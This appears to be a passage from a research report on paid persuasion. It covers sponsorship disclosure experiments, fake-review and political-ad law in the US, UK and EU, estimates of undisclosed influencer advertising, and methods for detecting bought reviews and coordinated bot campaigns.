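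Amazeen and Wojdynski similarly found that fewer than one in ten people in a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults recognised a sponsored news article as advertising. People who were younger, better educated or read the news mainly for information were more likely to recognise it.

Studies can also easily overcount the people who notice a disclosure. Amazeen and Muddiman (2017), in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, recruited 443 people online and showed most of them an article about turning ice cream into energy. Some saw the original, a Ben & Jerry's advertisement from the Guardian's website, with the label "Sponsored Content" in place of the author's name. Others saw a version with a reporter's name and without the brand. When asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, 34% of those who saw the sponsored version said yes, but so did 21% of those who saw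 the ordinary article. Some people remembered banner advertisements that did not exist. Only 19 of the 248 people who saw the sponsored version, or about 8%, reported advertising and gave the label as their reason. Others who recognised the advertising relied on the article's tone, the repetition of the brand name or a link at the end.

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and presumably read more carefully than someone scrolling through the news. But the experiments date from the early years of online native advertising, and readers may have learned to spot disclosures since then. If they haven't, a buyer who has to disclose a payment can lose almost no credibility by wording the disclosure vaguely and putting it where few people look.

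Inattention does not seem to fully explain the small average effects in the meta-analysis. Many people apparently notice that someone paid and do not mind much. If only a quarter of participants noticed a disclosure, and it affected nobody else, the effect on those who noticed would be four times the average. Eisend and colleagues could check this roughly because some samples contained only people who were aware of the disclosure. Recognition of advertising was much higher in those samples (0.396, compared with 0.209), but credibility fell only slightly more (−0.161, compared with −0.127), and attitude to the brand fell slightly less. Neither of the last two differences was significant. The question is not settled, because there were only seven such estimates for credibility and eleven for brand attitude.

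### What readers think once they notice

In Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment, people who saw an article labelled as advertising rated it as favourably and found it as credible as people who saw an ordinary article. But those who recognised it as advertising liked it less and found it less credible. Amazeen and Wojdynski likewise found that readers who recognised the advertisement mentally argued against it more, and that those who had come for information also thought less of the content.

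These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of recognition. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a label, but not who notices it. A person who spots an advertisement disguised as news may have been suspicious of the article, or of the media in general, before reading it. Amazeen and Muddiman also ran a fairer test. Before showing people the sponsored article, they warned about half of them that someone other than the publisher had paid for it. The warning raised the share who reported seeing advertising from 25% to 40%, but made no difference to their intention to buy the company's products. But the comparison of buying intentions included only about 80 people and could have missed a moderate effect.

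Readers who recognised the advertisement also found the publisher less credible. Amazeen and Muddiman placed the article either on the site of a well-known newspaper (the New York Times for Democrats, the Wall Street Journal for Republicans) or on an invented news site called UpdateNews.com. The invented site's average credibility rating was 4.93 out of 7 among people who saw the ordinary article and 3.53 among those who recognised the advertisement from its label, although very few people were in the second group. The newspapers lost less credibility. Among people who thought they had seen advertising, 41% identified the article as an advertisement when it appeared on a newspaper's site, compared with 67% when it appeared on the invented site.

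An advertiser therefore does best to buy space from a publisher that readers already trust, because fewer of them will recognise that what they are reading there is an advertisement. The publisher risks its reputation in return for the fee. Part of the damage from being found out falls on the publisher rather than the advertiser, and that part deters the advertiser only if publishers raise their prices or refuse the business.

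### Disclosed influencer posts

Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, combined 1,531 results from 251 papers on what makes paid recommendations by social media influencers work. When experimenters added a disclosure, it increased persuasion knowledge, which is people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, with an average correlation of 0.36. It had no significant effect on the other outcomes measured. The average correlations were −0.01 for consumers' attitude, 0.01 for engagement such as likes and comments, 0.06 for intention to buy and 0.10 for the influencer's credibility.

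These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first premise. Followers understood that the post was an advertisement, and on average they thought no less of it. The 95% confidence interval for attitude, which is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.09 to 0.07, just excluding the −0.108 that Eisend and colleagues had found for attitude to the brand. The interval for credibility was much wider (−0.19 to 0.39) and is compatible with either real harm or real benefit. Pan and colleagues suggest that followers have come to accept disclosure as routine, which fits the weakening that Eisend and colleagues observed over time.

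The effect of disclosure varied by product, slightly improving attitudes toward products that express the owner's identity (0.12) and slightly worsening attitudes toward functional ones (−0.08). Perhaps this is because people can see how a dress looks on a paid endorser but must take the endorser's word that a detergent removes stains. More importantly, Pan and colleagues found no studies that measured disclosure's effect on actual purchases or sales.

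Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *Reputation Burning*, studied how sponsorship affected influencers' subscriber counts, using 85,669 YouTube videos by 861 English-speaking beauty and lifestyle influencers. They could not assign sponsorship at random, so they compared subscriber changes for sponsored and unsponsored videos, giving more weight to the unsponsored videos that most resembled the sponsored ones. According to INFORMS's *Study Reveals Hidden Economic Cost of Sponsored Content for Social Media Influencers*, the publisher's account of the research, a sponsored video reduced an influencer's subscriber count by 0.19% on average, compared with an equivalent unsponsored one. The loss was greater for influencers with larger followings. Zhang and Cheng (2023), in *Impact of Brand Sponsorship on Influencers-Audience Engagement*, an earlier version of the same research, found that viewers' engagement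 and comments differed more between sponsored and unsponsored videos when the influencer was more popular.

For someone with a million subscribers, 0.19% is 1,900 people. If the sponsor pays $10,000, she loses money only if each lost subscriber was worth more than about $5 to her. One sponsored video a week would leave her with roughly 9% fewer subscribers after a year than if she had made none. The risk of losing her audience's trust was supposed to keep the camping reviewer honest, but the loss seems real but small. Part of it may arise because sponsored videos are duller than unsponsored ones in ways that the matching did not capture. The loss affects the sponsor only if influencers charge more to make up for it.

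Companies seem to get good value from paid influencers even though audiences discount disclosed endorsements. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments and found that influencers were more effective than celebrities, computer-generated influencers or the brand's own posts. The influencers' credibility and attractiveness accounted for the effect. Most people know that a brand's own post is an advertisement, so paid influencers evidently keep some of the advantage of seeming independent. It is less clear how much of that advantage would remain if followers noticed a disclosure label on every post.

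### When disclosure helps the speaker

Detailed disclosure sometimes makes people trust a paid message more. Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019), in *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites*, showed 453 people a native advertisement with one of four disclosures. Two were standard labels, "partner content" and "sponsored by" followed by the brand's name. The other two gave more detail about either who had written the advertisement or how advertising revenue supports the news site. Before asking for opinions, the researchers told everyone that they had just seen an advertisement. People who had received a detailed disclosure considered it more transparent, which raised the credibility of native advertising, advertisers and the news media in general.

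The result shows that people who already know they have read an advertisement prefer a clear label to a vague one, but not that a clear label is better for the advertiser than a hidden payment nobody discovers. Advertisers benefit from disclosing payment when readers are likely to find out anyway. Amazeen and Wojdynski similarly found that readers were most receptive to native advertising when they thought the publisher had been open about it.

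Krouwer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, including one by Carr and Hayes (2014) on blog posts, in which clear disclosure did no harm or even helped. Bloggers often disclose that a company gave them a product to try. By Kelley's discounting principle, this should reduce their credibility less than disclosing a fee, since a free lipstick is a weaker alternative explanation for praise than $5,000. Eisend and colleagues included disclosures of free products but did not compare them with disclosures of payment, so their averages cannot confirm this prediction.

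How a blogger words a disclosure may affect her credibility as much as what the sponsor gave her. Hwang and Jeong (2016) found that a simple statement of sponsorship made a blogger less credible, but that the loss disappeared when she added that all opinions were her own. This addition seems to work even though a dishonest blogger could write it just as easily.

Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when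 they did.

The estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 among those who did not know and $14 among those with unbiased advisers. Disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more when their conflict is disclosed either to make up for the discount they expect or because they feel that people who have been warned can look after themselves.

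The model by Kartik and colleagues predicts the same extra exaggeration, but it also predicts that aware listeners will correct for it perfectly, which the people in the experiment did not do. The danger is greatest when speakers choose their own claims, as financial advisers and doctors do, because they have more room to exaggerate than an actor reading a script.

### Forgetting who paid

The effects so far were measured within minutes or, for subscribers, over a fairly short period after a video. People may forget who sponsored a message sooner than they forget the message. Psychologists call the resulting delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. In the classic demonstration, in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Immediately afterwards, the articles attributed to trustworthy sources had changed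 more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students who had read articles attributed to untrustworthy sources had moved towards the views in them. In a later experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, the difference came back when they reminded people of the source.

Suppose that an article raises readers' opinion of a company from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale, but only to 55 if a note says who paid for it. After six weeks, readers who never saw the note may have drifted down to 62 as the arguments fade. Readers who saw it may have risen to 58, because they still remember some of the arguments but no longer connect them with the sponsor. The note's effect would then have shrunk from 15 points to 4.

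Researchers argued for decades over whether the sleeper effect was real, because many attempts to reproduce it failed. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available experiments and found that persuasion did grow over time when both the arguments and the reason to distrust them had made a strong impression at the start. It grew more among people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and when people learned the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it. The likely explanation is that people who know about the sponsor from the beginning read sceptically and never absorb the arguments, whereas people who find out later have already absorbed them and can stop connecting them with the sponsor.

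The effect of late disclosure, which caused by far the largest immediate discount in Eisend and colleagues' data, is therefore also the most likely to fade. Most sleeper-effect experiments used biased or ignorant sources rather than secretly paid ones, and people may remember a scandal that angers them longer than a line under a headline. But a discount measured five minutes after a disclosure is a poor predictor of opinions a month later. A voter who reads an article in September may remember only its arguments in November. The immediate discount is more relevant to a shopper who buys the same afternoon and still remembers the warning.

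## What the law requires to be disclosed, and how far it is obeyed

In disclosure experiments, a researcher tells people about the payment. Outside experiments, the buyer or the endorser has to tell them, usually because the law requires it. These laws are fairly strict about products and much looser about politics. On social media, most of the people they cover seem to ignore them.

### American rules on endorsements and reviews

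Under the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 16 CFR Part 255, an endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could change how much weight people give to the endorsement, if a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect that connection. Such connections include money, free or discounted products, family ties and the chance of winning a prize (FTC, 2025). A film star in a television commercial need not mention her fee, because viewers expect it. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show must say during the interview that the clinic pays him, and a line in the closing credits is not enough. If a developer gives a reviewer a 99-cent app and $50, the reviewer must disclose the payment, not just the free app.

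Disclosing a payment does not always prevent deception. A website that sells places in its headphone rankings deceives readers even if it mentions the payments, because the payments decide the order. A seller may pay $30 for each review, whether good or bad, as long as the reviewers disclose that they were paid. But if their ratings noticeably raise the product's average score, the seller probably also needs to put a notice beside the average. Such a notice partly addresses the problem of misleading totals seen in the stadium letters.

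According to the FTC's Endorsement Guides in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the advertiser, the endorser and any agency or review broker between them may all be liable for a hidden payment. Advertisers should tell endorsers what to disclose, monitor their posts and act when they don't comply. But the Guides only interpret a general ban on deceptive practices, and a company does not normally pay a civil penalty the first time it breaks that ban. The FTC doubted that suing companies one at a time without such penalties would deter them.

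The FTC therefore wrote a rule that carries penalties, the Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials (16 CFR Part 465), which took full effect on 21 October 2024. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation by the end of 2025, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter for companies it suspected of breaking the Rule. A business may not write or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A business that buys such a review is liable if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, present a review site they control as independent, or claim to show all their reviews while hiding the bad ones. Managers may not review their own company without saying who they are.

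The Rule does not stop a company from giving every reviewer a free kettle regardless of what they write. Only the Guides require those reviewers to disclose the gift. The Rule's bans on fake and bought reviews apply only to commercial entities and their products, so they do not cover a front group that campaigns against a tax.

### American enforcement

The FTC used the Rule sparingly at first. By late December 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had identified ten warning letters and one case that alleged a violation. The defendant, Growth Cave, was accused mainly of making false claims about earnings.

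Cases became more frequent in 2026. In April the FTC acted against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, reported allegations that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website and that the company had bought more than 150 fake social media profiles. The FTC later announced a final order with a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. If employees wrote 3,000 reviews, the maximum penalty would be about $159 million. The $750,000 payment, which also settles the claims about children's height, works out at $250 a review. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the reviews probably predate the Rule.

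In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed repair business that employed no technicians. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties over reviews that the defendants, their employees and their relatives allegedly wrote, and over others that the defendants allegedly bought.

Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) compares two more lawsuits, both filed in October. Digital Forensics allegedly misled victims of sexual blackmail into paying at least $60 million for help it did not provide. It also allegedly paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in various places, as if it had done work there. GovAssist, which allegedly posed as part of the government to sell passport services, advertised reviews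 that the FTC considers fabricated. The complaint against GovAssist does not identify who wrote or bought the reviews and does not allege a violation of the Rule. A company that hides the origin of its reviews well enough may therefore avoid the civil penalties, even if the FTC has concluded that the reviews are fake.

The largest sum came in November, when Shein agreed to pay $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026) reported the FTC's allegation that the clothing retailer automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy", but put lower-rated reviews with similar wording through extra screening. The allegation concerns suppressing unfavorable reviews rather than buying favorable ones, and the settlement also covers late deliveries, customer service and the origin of Shein's cotton.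 Shein did not admit wrongdoing, and ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews* noted that a judge still had to approve the agreement.

In all of these cases, the reviews accompanied some other alleged deception. A company that buys two hundred reviews for a decent kettle is not much like these defendants, and it probably faces less legal risk.

### Fake reviews in the UK and the EU

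Since 6 April 2025, the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide cases without going to court. According to Mondaq's *Moving At Pace*, the CMA can fine a company £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

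In July 2025 the CMA reviewed more than 100 businesses' websites and found that over half could be breaking the rules. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* described the five investigations that followed in March 2026. The CMA is investigating whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews and whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked its staff to praise its crematoria. It is also investigating whether Just Eat inflated some restaurants' ratings, and whether Autotrader's site left out one-star reviews that Feefo had moderated. When the CMA opened the cases, it had made no findings against any of the companies. These are established companies with real products, so the CMA seems more willing than the FTC to pursue a company for bought reviews alone.

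Emma Cochrane, who runs consumer protection at the CMA, reported in October that the authority had settled seven cases since April and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million (*Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026). That total covers consumer law in general, including £4.2 million from AA Driving School for leaving a compulsory fee out of its advertised prices.

In the EU, Directive 2019/2161 added fake reviews to the list of practices that every member state must ban outright, with effect from 28 May 2022. Traders may not submit or commission false reviews, or claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. A site can still publish reviews it does not check, but it must disclose that they are unchecked. When an infringement harms consumers in several countries and their authorities act together, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of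 the trader's turnover in those countries.

### Political campaigns, lobbying and court briefs

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and shows the sponsor and the election or law it concerns. The label leads to a longer notice that gives the amount spent and, in broad terms, where the money came from. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or budget. The regulation covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. It does not cover opinions expressed in a personal capacity, so when a party secretly pays an influencer, her post appears to need no label.

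American federal law does not require influencers paid by political campaigns to tell their followers about the payment. Campaigns have to report their spending, but the money often passes through a consulting firm, so the influencer's name may not appear in the reports. In 2022 the Federal Election Commission extended its disclaimer rule to messages placed for a fee on another person's website or app, but it did not adopt a proposal to include messages that people are paid to promote. The FTC's Guides do not apply either, because they cover only commercial endorsements. A few states, including California and Texas, do require influencers to label paid election posts.

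The rules are weaker still for grassroots lobbying, which means persuading citizens to press lawmakers. In 1954 the Supreme Court read an earlier lobbying law as covering pressure on Congress through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which replaced that law, requires people to register only if they or their colleagues contact officials directly. If the stadium consultant worked on a federal bill but never spoke to a legislator or an official herself, she would not have to register, however many letter-writers she recruited. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to drop from an ethics bill a requirement that firms report paid grassroots campaigns. Many states require some reporting, and charities have to tell the tax authorities what they spend on grassroots lobbying, but no federal register shows who paid for a particular letter campaign.

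Interest groups also try to influence appeal courts by filing friend-of-the-court briefs. Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires a group to disclose whether a party to the case helped write its brief or paid for it. But the group need not disclose that a party provides a third of its general budget. The judiciary's rules committees developed an amendment that would require disclosure once a party has provided at least 25% of the group's annual revenue. It had not taken effect by late November 2026, because the timetable for federal court rules allowed 1 December 2026 at the earliest. Even under the amendment, a group would not have to disclose that a wealthy donor who is not a party to the case supports its general budget.

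### Machine speakers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems for talking to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images and sound so that software can recognise them as synthetic, though systems already on the market have a few more months to comply. Anyone who uses AI to generate published text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

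California's bot-disclosure law has been in force since 1 July 2019. It forbids deceiving people in the state into thinking an automated account is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. Because the law refers to votes in an election, it seems not to cover bots that write to legislators about a bill.

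Neither law requires disclosure of who is paying. An account could say it is a bot without naming its sponsor and comply with both laws, though advertising rules might still apply.

In 2024 the FTC also took action against Rytr, alleging that its AI service generated detailed reviews whose specifics had nothing to do with what the user had entered. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A seller who publishes such fakes as customer reviews still breaks the reviews Rule.

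### How many paid posts carry a disclosure

Researchers have to infer which unlabelled posts were paid for, because the payments are hidden. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, did this for Twitter. They collected all posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings. About 773,000 of the posts carried a disclosure such as "#ad", and 100.7 million did not.

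They then trained a program to tell paid posts from unpaid ones by their wording. They used disclosed posts as the paid examples, assuming that brands want the same sales language whether or not a post is labelled. For the unpaid examples, they chose unlabelled posts that contained at least one of the most common phrases in unlabelled posts, such as "laugh out loud" and "last night", and none of the most common phrases in disclosed advertisements, such as "limited edition". Before training, they deleted all of these phrases so that the program could not learn how they had sorted the examples. On new posts, it recognised 89.2% of the paid examples and 91.8% of the unpaid ones.

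Among the remaining 97 million unlabelled posts, the program classified 24% as paid. This needs correcting, because a program that mistakes 8.2% of unpaid posts for paid ones would flag some even if nobody had paid for anything. If the true share of paid posts is *s*, the program should flag

0.892 × *s* + 0.082 × (1 − *s*)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.24 makes *s* just under 20%, or about 19 million hidden advertisements. With only 773,000 disclosed ones, 96% of paid posts were undisclosed.

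Ershov and colleagues also calculated a lower bound, this time using a random sample of all unlabelled posts as their "unpaid" examples, including some that were secretly paid for. The program therefore learned to treat more sales language as normal and flagged fewer posts, but the undisclosed share was still 82%. That share corresponds to only about 3.5 million posts, so the two estimates imply very different amounts of hidden advertising even though the percentages are fairly close.

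The 82% figure is a lower bound only if the assumptions about language hold. The program detects sales language rather than payment, so it may misclassify an unpaid customer who repeats a slogan to enter a prize draw. Ershov and colleagues think their method is more likely to miss hidden advertisements than to flag unpaid posts, because influencers have more reason to hide a payment when a post sounds natural, but they acknowledge that they cannot test this. They found that posts classified as paid were more positive about the brand, which supports the classification but does not prove it, because enthusiastic customers are positive too.

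Some of the earlier research Ershov and colleagues cite avoids this problem. Mathur and colleagues studied affiliate links, which earn the person who posts them a commission on sales and so reveal the financial interest. They found no disclosure in 93% of cases on YouTube and 95% on Pinterest. In a European Commission check of 576 influencers, only 20% disclosed their advertising systematically. The true figure for Twitter may well be below 96%, but it seems safe to say that influencers did not disclose most of their paid posts. Ershov and colleagues also warn that research which relies on labels to identify sponsorship, including Cheng and Zhang's work on YouTube subscribers, may count undisclosed sponsored material as unsponsored.

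During the period studied, the FTC issued guidance for social media in December 2015, sent letters to 90 prominent influencers and marketers in 2017, and explained in 2019 which labels to use and where to put them. Despite these increased efforts, the average brand still left 94.4% of its paid posts undisclosed in 2021, down from 98.4% in 2014. When the FTC said that labels should come at the beginning of a post, only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved them. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began to disclose a much larger share of their paid posts. The data end before the reviews Rule and the recent cases, so compliance may have improved since.

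### Why concealment pays

A brand gains by hiding a payment when the sales it would lose by disclosing it exceed the penalty multiplied by the chance of being penalized. If a label would lose the brand $500 in sales and the penalty is $50,000, hiding the payment is profitable as long as fewer than one in a hundred hidden posts is penalized. Ershov and colleagues describe a much smaller risk. The FTC learns of hidden advertising mainly from consumer complaints, and when they wrote, it had never fined an influencer. It had fined only one brand, the diet tea maker Teami, which paid $1 million. A celebrity can charge about $250,000 for one post, so the fine was about the price of four celebrity posts.

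A duty to disclose therefore puts honest sellers at a disadvantage unless regulators catch dishonest ones. An influencer who labels her posts may lose work to one who doesn't, and followers who compare the two will think only she is paid. Those who keep disclosing will tend to be people who lose little from a label or would lose a lot from a scandal. In the Twitter data, brands founded before 2000 disclosed more than younger ones.

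Readers also learn very little from a missing label. If everyone obeyed the law, every unlabelled post would be unpaid. But Ershov and colleagues' main estimate is that advertisers paid for 19.4% of all posts in the sample and 18.8% of those without a label, so a missing label should barely change a reader's view of whether a post was paid for. Readers who assume that people obey the law will trust unlabelled posts far more than these figures justify. With such readers, a disclosure law that few people follow makes a hidden payment more valuable to the buyer than it would be with no law.

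Many buyers hide payments even though disclosures shown alongside the content do little harm in experiments. Brands may overestimate how much audiences mind, or they may not bother with labels because they face no consequences for leaving them out. If labels do as little harm as the experiments suggest, even a modest chance of a penalty should persuade many buyers to comply. German Instagram influencers, who face stringent rules, left an estimated 40% to 60% of their paid posts undisclosed, which is still a lot but well below the American figures.

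## How concealed payment is detected

When neither the buyer nor the endorser discloses a payment, the audience learns of it only if somebody else discovers it. Platforms, researchers and journalists look at the wording of messages, the links between accounts, the timing of posts, and documents such as contracts and emails. Software can check wording, links and timing across millions of messages, but it usually finds only signs that accounts are acting together or that a text is unusual. Proof of payment nearly always comes from documents or people who took part.

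### Reading the text

Most people cannot tell a fake review from a real one by reading it. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels and paid online workers a dollar each to invent 400 more about the same hotels. Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of which were fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than chance. All three were too trusting and spotted only 19% to 36% of the fakes. Treating a review as fake whenever any of the three suspected it would have caught 61% of the fakes but also wrongly flagged 40% of the honest reviews.

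Software did much better, with nearly 90% accuracy on hotels whose reviews it had not seen. The researchers' program counted words, short word sequences and psychological categories such as emotional terms, and learned from labelled examples which were more common in fakes. The fakes read more like imaginative writing, and the results fitted earlier findings that liars have trouble with spatial detail. The same group later added negative reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), people were 61% accurate on the negative reviews and 57% on the positive ones, and software was more accurate on both.

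The 90% figure probably overstates how well such a program would work on a real shopping site. The workers were describing hotels they had presumably never visited, whereas a customer who gets a refund for a five-star review has the product and can describe it accurately. Paid reviewers also want to get past the site's filters, and if they learn which phrases a filter looks for, they can easily leave them out.

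Language models have made fake reviews even harder to detect by reading them. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people told real product reviews from machine-written ones 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that judged the same kind of reviews did equally badly or worse. People were too suspicious of praise and were most easily fooled by negative fakes. This is the reverse of the earlier hotel result, perhaps because shoppers have since learned to expect paid praise. The models tended to assume that reviews were real and relied on superficial features such as length.

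Programs built to recognise machine-written text can do better, but their accuracy depends on which model wrote it. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test of one such program, Binoculars. The test measured how often Binoculars rated a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one, so guessing would score 50%. Binoculars scored at least 88% for several models but only 55% for Claude.

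Detectors also give different results on the same text. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) ran two, MELD and GigaCheck, on 415,248 academic peer reviews written since 2023. MELD flagged 37% of the reviews, GigaCheck flagged 14%, and 12% were flagged by both. Both detectors flag almost no reviews from before ChatGPT. But when a language model polished human reviews while keeping every point, MELD flagged 39.5% of them, and GigaCheck flagged fewer.

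Detectors of machine-written text don't show whether someone paid for a review or whether the customer exists. A customer who has software polish her review is still a real speaker, like a citizen who signs a machine-written letter, and the detectors will miss a paid reviewer who writes every word himself.

### Mapping who reviewed what

A seller can change the wording of a fake review more easily than it can find new people to post one. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to look for products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than individual fake reviews.

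In 2020, researchers tracked about 23 private Facebook groups a day in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The groups had about 16,000 members each on average, and sellers posted about 568 requests a day in each one. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. Research assistants recorded roughly 1,500 products from these requests, and the researchers compared them with 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

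The researchers then built a network in which two products are connected if the same person reviewed both. People who review an ordinary kettle may also have reviewed a novel or a bicycle pump, but those products will rarely have other reviewers in common. If the kettle's seller recruited its reviewers, the same recruits probably also reviewed a phone charger and a lamp, so those products are connected to each other too. The clustering coefficient measures how many of the possible pairs among a product's connections are themselves connected. If a kettle is connected to five other products, those five form ten pairs, and if eight of the pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 0.8. The two most useful measures were this coefficient and eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product shares reviewers with products that are themselves well connected.

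He and colleagues trained programs on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

| Information the program used | Buyers of reviews it caught | Other products it correctly cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| Ratings, dates, helpful votes and similar data | 75% | 86% | 81% |
| Text of the reviews | 56% | 93% | 77% |
| Images | 34% | 79% | 60% |
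| All of these | 83% | 88% | 86% |

The network did only slightly better overall than ratings and dates. It caught the most buyers, which He et al. consider important for a platform that wants to avoid false accusations. But false accusations depend on the second column of percentages, where text did best. The better argument for the network is that sellers cannot easily disguise it while they all recruit from the same limited pool of people.

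Some of the 16% of comparison products that the network program wrongly flagged may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers were not looking. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck said that when he sees ten nearly identical white-noise machines on Amazon, he can "almost guarantee" that all the sellers are buying reviews. He also said that products with bought reviews tend to attract an unusual number of one-star reviews complaining about quality or value, which shoppers can see.

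A platform may not have a list of known buyers to train a program on. He and colleagues therefore sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups using network and other data. Two of the groups contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. This evidence is weaker than that from the first test because the researchers identified the suspects with their own program, which also relied heavily on the network.

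Outsiders can apply similar methods to public data. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, detected 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Among the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products they had seen in Facebook recruitment groups. The second figure is more informative, because a method can catch nearly all recruits by flagging nearly everyone. The other 13 bursts may also have involved recruited reviewers, since nobody sees every recruitment group.

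They also estimated that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchasers on Amazon in 2023 came from these suspicious clusters. Meng and colleagues warned that review sites are open to mechanised fraud unless they verify purchases reliably. Verification keeps out invented customers, but it doesn't stop the reviewers recruited on Facebook, because they really do buy the product.

### Posting in step

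Political campaigns leave different traces, because their accounts don't need to review anything. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, looked for accounts that posted identical messages within a minute of each other, or that reposted the same message within a minute of each other on at least ten occasions. Across 33 large campaigns, nearly all of which Twitter had already identified and removed, the method found an average of 74% of a campaign's accounts.

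They attribute this to hired workers doing as little as they can get away with. A volunteer who cares about a cause writes her own message or passes on a friend's, so similar posts spread over hours or days, whereas a worker with a quota copies the same text into several accounts. Many of the campaigns were also busiest during office hours and went quiet on local days off, such as Friday for those from Muslim-majority countries.

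The researchers compared campaign accounts with similarly active ordinary accounts from the same country and, in a stricter test, with accounts that also used the same hashtags. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the method detected over 80% of campaign accounts and flagged about 1% of ordinary ones. In a German campaign for Covid vaccination that appeared to be genuine, participants showed no more coordination than random users. Reposting, regardless of timing, was a poor sign of astroturfing because real supporters do it too.

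The 74% average applies only to campaigns that somebody had already caught. Twitter may have found some of them by looking for similar patterns, in which case the method would find them again. Schoch and colleagues partly addressed this with a South Korean secret service campaign from 2012, whose account names came from agents' laptops. The method might have missed other campaigns. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* examined accounts that shared the same links and found little or no coordination over short periods in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns labelled 2019, though later campaigns from both countries showed it.

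Software can now write a different message for every account, which weakens any method that looks for copies. In mid-2023, a team including Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, found more than a thousand automated accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. They named the network fox8 after one of the fake news sites it advertised. In an article republished by Salon, Menczer explained that the operators had carelessly failed to filter out some of ChatGPT's refusals, so accounts occasionally posted messages that began "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with this request". The accounts also talked to each other and to real people, which led Twitter's recommendation system to promote them.

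Botometer, a standard tool that Menczer's own group developed to recognise automated accounts, could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones, and neither could programs trained to detect AI-written text. When Pew Research Center used Botometer for *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), one study had put its accuracy at about 86%, and Pew still wrote of "suspected bots" to allow for errors. A detector's accuracy on one generation of accounts evidently does not predict its accuracy on the next.

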